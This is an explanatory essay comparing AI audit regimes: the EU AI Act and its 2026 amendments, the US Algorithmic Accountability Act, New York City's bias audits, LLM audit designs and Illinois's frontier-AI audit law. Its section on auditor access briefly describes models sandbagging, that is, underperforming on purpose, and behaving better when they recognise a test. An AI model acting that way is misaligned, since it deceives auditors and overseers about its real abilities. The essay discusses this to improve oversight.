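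Jacobs and colleagues also question whether older product tests suit AI. In some of these tests, an assessor examines a sample of the product but not the organisation that makes it. This may work for a lift component that stays the same after leaving the factory. But a learning system can change, and even a fixed one may be too opaque for a single inspection to reveal much, so the assessor needs to know how the provider will detect and handle unexpected behaviour. They conclude that assessors should examine both the system and the organisation, and keep monitoring the system after release. Mökander made much the same argument for combining narrow and broad audits.

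All four authors work for Germany's national accreditation body, which oversees conformity assessment bodies. They write in a personal capacity, but their jobs give them a professional stake in outside assessment. Their argument is based on a law-by-law comparison that readers can check, and the medical-device example is persuasive regardless of their interests.

### The 2026 amendments

Legislators have since addressed one of these criticisms. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) replaced paragraph 3 of Article 43, which covers AI in regulated products. Assessment must now cover the provider's quality management system, with continuing surveillance of it, as well as the technical documentation. The Commission had proposed adding the quality check but dropping the specific duties to examine documentation and test the system.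 Jacobs and colleagues warned that this would reverse the weakness, because an assessor could approve the organisation without examining its AI. The final text includes the quality check and keeps those duties.

The regulation did not change paragraph 2, so providers of hiring and credit-scoring systems still assess themselves. The classification of AI in products still depends on third-party assessment under product law, so the loophole for custom-made medical devices remains. The regulation also moved machinery out of the group of products that the Act's own assessment rules cover directly.

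A less prominent change affects who picks the auditor. Some high-risk systems that need outside assessment run on a general-purpose model from the same company or group. The Commission's AI Office is now responsible for assessing these systems before release, with exceptions such as AI in regulated products. The Commission will delegate the work to notified bodies. The provider still pays, but no longer chooses who assesses the system. The arrangement covers few systems, because most Annex III providers need no outside assessment.

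According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, the amendments to the EU AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026. They delay the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national arrangements were running late. The rules will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

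The delay has a lasting effect because systems already on the market on those dates fall under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. If the invented bank releases its loan software in November 2027 and never significantly changes the design, it may never have to assess the software. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

### Monitoring after release

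Providers of systems that fall under the rules must write a monitoring plan and include it in the technical documentation. They must then gather evidence on whether their systems still comply, correct any failures and report serious incidents to the authorities. This makes it a legal requirement to do the kind of continuous auditing that Mökander and Floridi called for. Such monitoring could reveal, for example, that a credit model has become less accurate for one group as the economy changed.

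But the provider often doesn't operate the system. If a software firm sells the loan model to the bank, the bank sees the applicants and may hold the logs, so the firm depends on the bank for evidence. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the plan. If it publishes them on that date, providers of Annex III systems will have three months to use them before the rules apply.

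Jacobs and colleagues point out that internal control has no equivalent of a notified body's continuing surveillance. The provider checks its monitoring system once before release, and no outside assessor routinely returns to see whether it is working. Public authorities can still investigate, and those that enforce fundamental rights can obtain a provider's documentation through the market surveillance authority, a legal power that voluntary auditors never had. But this power helps only if somebody suspects a problem and the authority has the staff to pursue it.

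### The American bill

In February 2022, Democratic members of the US Congress introduced a bill with a similar purpose. According to McCarthy Tétrault's *U.S. House and Senate Reintroduce the Algorithmic Accountability Act* (2022), a law firm's summary, the bill would have required companies to assess the impact of the automated systems they use and sell, under rules from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency.

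Both proposals combined checks before release with checks afterwards, and neither was meant to stop companies from automating decisions. They differed mainly in what they regulated. The European draft applied to "AI systems" and identified which were high-risk. The American bill applied to any automated system that helped to make "critical decisions", such as those about jobs, education and loans. This avoided the argument over what counts as AI, which had taken AstraZeneca so much effort. A simple scoring formula that decides who gets a loan would fall within the bill because of its effect on applicants.

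The bill also required companies to describe the existing decision process and explain how automation would improve it. Mökander and Floridi had wanted ethics-based audits to include the same comparison. The European draft left it out and would have been better with it.

The Americans, in turn, could have learned from the wider scope of the European draft. The US bill applied only to large companies, with turnover above $50 million, equity value above $250 million or data on more than a million people. It left out government agencies, even though local authorities use software to help decide which families to investigate for child neglect. A large company might also have avoided the bill's requirements by contracting its decisions out to a small one. The European draft covered both public bodies and small firms, and offered the latter help with the cost.

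The US bill was also vaguer than the European draft about evidence. It required companies to look for differences in "performance" between groups, but let them define performance narrowly. A bank could approve equal shares of applicants from two groups, offer one group smaller loans, and report no difference. Companies only had to compare groups by characteristics they held information on, so they could avoid the analysis by not collecting the data. The European draft described assessors, procedures and certificates, while the bill left most such details to the FTC.

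Digital Policy Alert's *Introduction of Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 in US House and Senate* records that the bill failed on 3 January 2023, when that Congress ended without passing it. Its supporters introduced new versions in 2023 and 2025.

### New York City's bias audits

Hilliard (2023) observes in *US Algorithmic Accountability Act* that, without a general federal law, American rules have mostly dealt with particular uses of AI. New York City's Local Law 144 is the most instructive example because it makes independent audits compulsory. Under the law, which the city has enforced since July 2023, employers may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The auditor must not have helped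 to develop or use the tool, but the employer or the vendor can pay for the audit.

The audit is narrow and technical. For each sex and each racial or ethnic group, and for combinations of them, the auditor calculates an impact ratio:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most-selected group}}$$

If a tool selects 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.30/0.60, or 0.5. A ratio of 1 for every group would mean demographic parity, so New York City has in effect chosen which fairness measure auditors report. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and continue using the tool, subject to other discrimination laws.

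The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide whether theirs do. If an employer publishes no audit, an outsider cannot tell whether it is exempt or ignoring the law. An employer whose tool does poorly in an audit could also stop using the tool, or decide that the law does not cover it, without publishing the results.

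## Auditing language models and frontier AI developers

New York can prescribe one calculation for every audit because all the tools its law covers help to select candidates. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has many uses. Its developer trains it on a vast body of text to produce likely continuations, and other companies then adapt it to write code, answer customers or screen job applicants.

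An audit designed around one intended purpose does not work for language models. In a functionality audit, the developer can describe the model's purpose only in general terms. In an impact audit, there are no decisions to examine before release, and afterwards most decisions are made inside products that other companies run. The auditor also lacks a clear baseline, because the same model may be used in hiring and medical diagnosis, which come under different laws. Auditing only the finished products would not solve the problem, because every product built on a model may inherit a fault in its training data, and the firms that sell those products cannot repair it.

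### Three layers

Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing large language models*, proposed three connected audits: a governance audit of the developer, a model audit before release, and application audits of products built on the model. They want outside auditors to carry out each audit and work with the companies to find and reduce risks. All LLM developers would have to undergo governance and model audits, while application audits would be more selective.

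Suppose a software firm builds a hiring assistant on another company's LLM. The assistant summarises CVs and ranks the applicants for an employer.

A governance auditor would start with the company that developed the LLM. This audit needs the deepest access, to documents, facilities, staff and training data, under non-disclosure agreements. The auditor reviews whether the company's management and quality checks can catch the risks of LLMs, compiles a dated record of how the company designed, trained and tested the model, and identifies who is responsible for what. The full report goes to the developer's managers and directors and usually stays private. Regulators and firms that build on the model receive selected parts, including the uses the developer intends and forbids. In this case, the developer might allow customers to use the model to rank applicants but forbid them to reject anyone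 without human review.

The model auditor tests the LLM itself and can inspect its training data and alter its parameters, but does not examine the organisation. Because an LLM has no single use, Mökander and colleagues suggest testing it on many possible uses and combining the results. They propose starting with four properties: performance, robustness to unexpected inputs, truthfulness, and information security. Information security here means how hard it is to extract the training data, which may include personal details. One test of truthfulness, TruthfulQA, consists of 817 questions in 38 subject areas and gives a percentage score. A high score does not show that the model will be truthful in a specialised field such as recruitment.

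Suppose this auditor finds that the model summarises CVs less accurately when they are written in unidiomatic English. The developer can retrain the model and must warn its customers. The auditor cannot say whether the flaw is unlawful discrimination, because that depends on how and in which country the model is used.

The application auditor begins with the developer's list of permitted uses and the model auditor's list of weaknesses. In the functionality part of the audit, the auditor checks that the hiring assistant is lawful, that the developer permits this use, and that the software firm has dealt with the problem of unidiomatic English. In the impact part, the auditor examines how the assistant treats applicants, which often requires only its inputs and outputs. For example, the auditor could submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. Social scientists have long tested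 human recruiters this way. In a 2004 experiment that Mökander describes, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers fictitious CVs, and those with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than similar ones with Black-sounding names.

Monitoring continues after launch, and the auditor publishes at least a summary of the results. Logs of the assistant's outputs go back to the developer. If the logs show that the assistant ranks people with career breaks too low, the software firm can change its instructions to the model, and the developer can revise the model and its documentation. At the next governance audit, auditors check whether the developer has a working procedure for acting on such reports, because without one it could keep selling a model with the same fault to other firms.

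The scheme assigns each problem to a company that can fix it, which improves on auditing the model or the product alone. But it depends on auditors and companies sharing useful information. The model auditor has to describe a weakness in terms a recruitment firm can use, and the firm has to share logs that may embarrass it and contain applicants' personal data. Whether this happens depends on who conducts the audits and who makes companies act on the findings, which Mökander and colleagues left open.

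Mökander and colleagues also admit limits that better coordination would not remove. Nobody has a fully satisfactory measure of a concept such as truthfulness, and a measure loses its value once developers train their models to score well on it. Working closely with a developer can compromise an auditor's independence. Some harms are beyond the scope of any technology audit. A translator may lose work to an LLM that passes every test, a harm they think social and political reform would address better.

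Mökander, Floridi and their co-authors based their auditing design on a review of 126 documents and more than 20 interviews, and did not test it on a real model. They expected it to work best while few companies could train LLMs and many customers shared the same model. Personalised versions would make model audits harder to standardise.

### From auditing systems to auditing companies

Researchers proposed examining a developer's procedures as well as its software before chatbots became popular. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji and colleagues designed an audit for a company's own staff to carry out during development. It has five stages: scoping (what the system is for and whom it might harm), mapping (who is involved in building and using it), artifact collection (gathering the documents), testing, and reflection (weighing the results and planning changes).

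Google researchers illustrated their audit framework with a fictional consulting firm that audits two client projects against its own five AI principles. The example was in effect an ethics-based audit, a year before Mökander and Floridi's proposal. VentureBeat's *Google researchers release audit framework to close AI accountability gap* quotes the team's hope that audits would at least leave a "transparency trail" of documents. Internal auditors can consult these documents more easily than outsiders can, but their employer decides who else may read them.

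In 2020, Miles Brundage and colleagues argued in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* that outside auditors should check developers' claims about safety, security, privacy and fairness. The report recommended a task force to study how to conduct and pay for such audits, rather than setting out a full procedure itself.

Brundage, a former policy chief at OpenAI, has since founded AVERI, a non-profit that promotes auditing. When it launched in January 2026, Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reported that no one required AI companies to follow any particular standard when testing their models and publishing the results. The same month, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) set out a much more detailed plan for auditing developers of "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best.

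They make the whole company the object of the audit, because an auditor can assess a product correctly and still misjudge the danger. A developer may run a more capable model internally, with fewer safeguards than the one it sells. It may change a filter or connect a new tool the week after the audit. A model that behaves well in a chat window may do harm when software lets it act over many steps. A company can also protect its public service while leaving the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, open to theft. The 2023 design addresses some of these risks through governance audits, but it treats model audits mainly as a check before release.

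Brundage and colleagues would judge companies against the law, industry practice, and the companies' own claims and policies. They focus on misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI. They leave risks that arise in particular settings to further assessments, so the hiring assistant would still need its application audit.

Their most useful idea is a scale of four assurance levels, which indicates how much the auditor took on trust. A level 1 audit covers one system, typically lasts a few weeks and relies heavily on the company's statements. It can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, but not deliberate concealment. At level 2, the auditor spends months interviewing staff, repeating some of the company's own tests and checking that the tested model is the one customers use. This can expose carelessness and selective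 reporting, but could still miss a hidden training run.

Level 3 adds years of monitoring and full access to the models. Level 4 is meant to withstand determined cheating and be strong enough to verify an international treaty. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered levels 3 and 4 not yet technically feasible, but thought level 3 might be ready by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027 if investment began soon.

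They estimate, with great uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. Large AI companies can afford that. Finding independent auditors may be harder, because the pool of experts is small and many hold shares in the companies they would audit. The plan would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit and create an oversight body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also see an urgent need for ways to pay auditors without making them depend on the companies they audit.

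Some of the many contributors to the proposal work for organisations that already test AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, and could gain from a larger market for audits. The proposal's account of what each level cannot detect is unusually frank for advocates, and is more credible than its rough costs and dates.

### The Illinois law

Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers when its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. The audit duty applies to companies that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). They must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first meet these conditions, whichever is later.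 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill before the legislature passed it (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*).

The law concerns "catastrophic" risks, such as a model materially contributing to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Each large developer must publish and follow a framework for identifying and reducing these risks. The auditor checks compliance with the law and assesses the developer's internal controls. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that auditors therefore check companies against their own standards.

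Illinois requires audits against a standard that the developer largely writes. The law specifies the subjects a framework must cover, but the developer sets the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous. A careless company with lax thresholds could pass an audit that a cautious company with strict thresholds narrowly fails. Publishing the frameworks offers some protection because outsiders can compare them, and a developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish its reasons within 30 days.

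The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the state Senate passed it, has stricter safeguards for independence than AstraZeneca's audit had. It bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other and forbids payment that depends on the result. The report must name the people involved, disclose conflicts of interest and carry the lead auditor's signature. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

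The developer must publish the report within 30 days of receiving it, but may remove material to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. Under the Senate text, the developer must describe and justify what it removed, as far as those concerns allow. Readers will still learn whether the auditor thought the company had substantially complied, which was never made public in AstraZeneca's case.

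The attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. Customers and investors may worry more about a published finding of non-compliance than about the penalty.

| Design | Baseline | Object examined | Auditor | Access | Timing | Consequence |
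|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raji and colleagues, 2020 | Company's own principles | AI system and its development | Company's staff | Internal | During development | Plan to reduce risks |
| Brundage and colleagues, 2020 | Developer's claims | AI systems and their development | Outside body | Secure access to private information | Left open | Left open |
| Mökander and colleagues, 2023 | Law, ethical principles and permitted uses | Developer, model and products | Outside bodies | Deepest for the developer, lightest for products | Before and after release | Reports and redesign; no enforcer named |
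| Brundage and colleagues, 2026 | Company's claims and policies, law and industry practice | Whole company | Accredited outside bodies | Deeper at each level | Periodic, after major changes and continuous | Public summary; assurance lapses after major changes |
| Illinois law | The law and developer's framework | Compliance and internal controls | Outside body hired by developer | Materials reasonably necessary | Annual from 2028 | Redacted report; penalties for violations |

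### What an auditor needs to see

According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators of frontier AI at the end of 2025 had only the access that ordinary users have. That access is enough to find direct evidence of some important problems, such as a hiring assistant that ranks two CVs differently when only the names differ, or a model that writes working code for a cyberattack.

Failing to find a problem in a language model is much weaker evidence than finding one. The auditor may not have found the right prompts, or the model may have performed below its real ability, which researchers call sandbagging. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in real use.

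Deeper access to the model helps with some of these doubts. An auditor who can switch off the safeguards learns what the model could do if they failed. One who can examine the model's internal activity or retrain it is more likely to uncover hidden abilities. Neither kind of access reveals whether the company has another model it never mentioned. The auditor needs records of how the company used its computing power to find that out, and some way to check that the records are complete.

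To assess a developer's conduct, auditors need access to its documents and staff. Suppose the hiring assistant marks down applicants with foreign names. Auditors can find the pattern in its outputs, and the training data may help explain it, but probably only the developer's test records would show whether the developer knew about the problem before release. In interviews, auditors might learn that an engineer raised the problem and a manager overruled the warning to meet a deadline. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to compare written policies with such accounts, since a company can keep good records of a procedure that its staff routinely bypass.

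Developers have serious reasons to limit auditors' access. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the company's safeguards, and every additional person or device with access gives thieves another target. At least two frontier companies have had research secrets stolen. An auditor who works for several competitors could carry ideas between them, even unintentionally. Privacy law and export controls may also restrict what a developer can show. Detailed descriptions of safeguards can help attackers get around those safeguards.

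Brundage and colleagues answer that other industries have found ways to share sensitive information. Companies considering a merger, for example, let selected people examine confidential files in isolated "clean rooms". AI auditors could similarly work on the developer's premises, use monitored computers and divide the material so that no one sees everything. The comparison has a limit, because anyone who obtains leaked weights can run the model, not just learn a secret as they would from a leaked contract. That risk is a good reason to keep weights on the developer's own machines, but it does little to justify refusing interviews or withholding records of safety decisions, which an auditor can read without access to the weights.

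Special hardware could let an auditor test a model without copying it and without revealing the test questions to the developer, who could otherwise train its next model on them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, have tried such a system, but as of January 2026 they had used it only on small models that were not in commercial use.

The Senate text of the Illinois law gives auditors all "materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. Its audit provisions do not require the auditor to test a model, so a review of documents and controls might satisfy them. The developer may also require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions are reasonable for weights or instructions that could help someone build a weapon, but if they applied to everything,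 the auditor would have little evidence to support the report and others would find it difficult to check the work. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to keep enough documentation for another auditor to verify the results, and to draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason. The Illinois text requires the report to describe the information the auditor reviewed, so readers may be able to tell a thorough audit from a superficial one unless the developer redacts that part.
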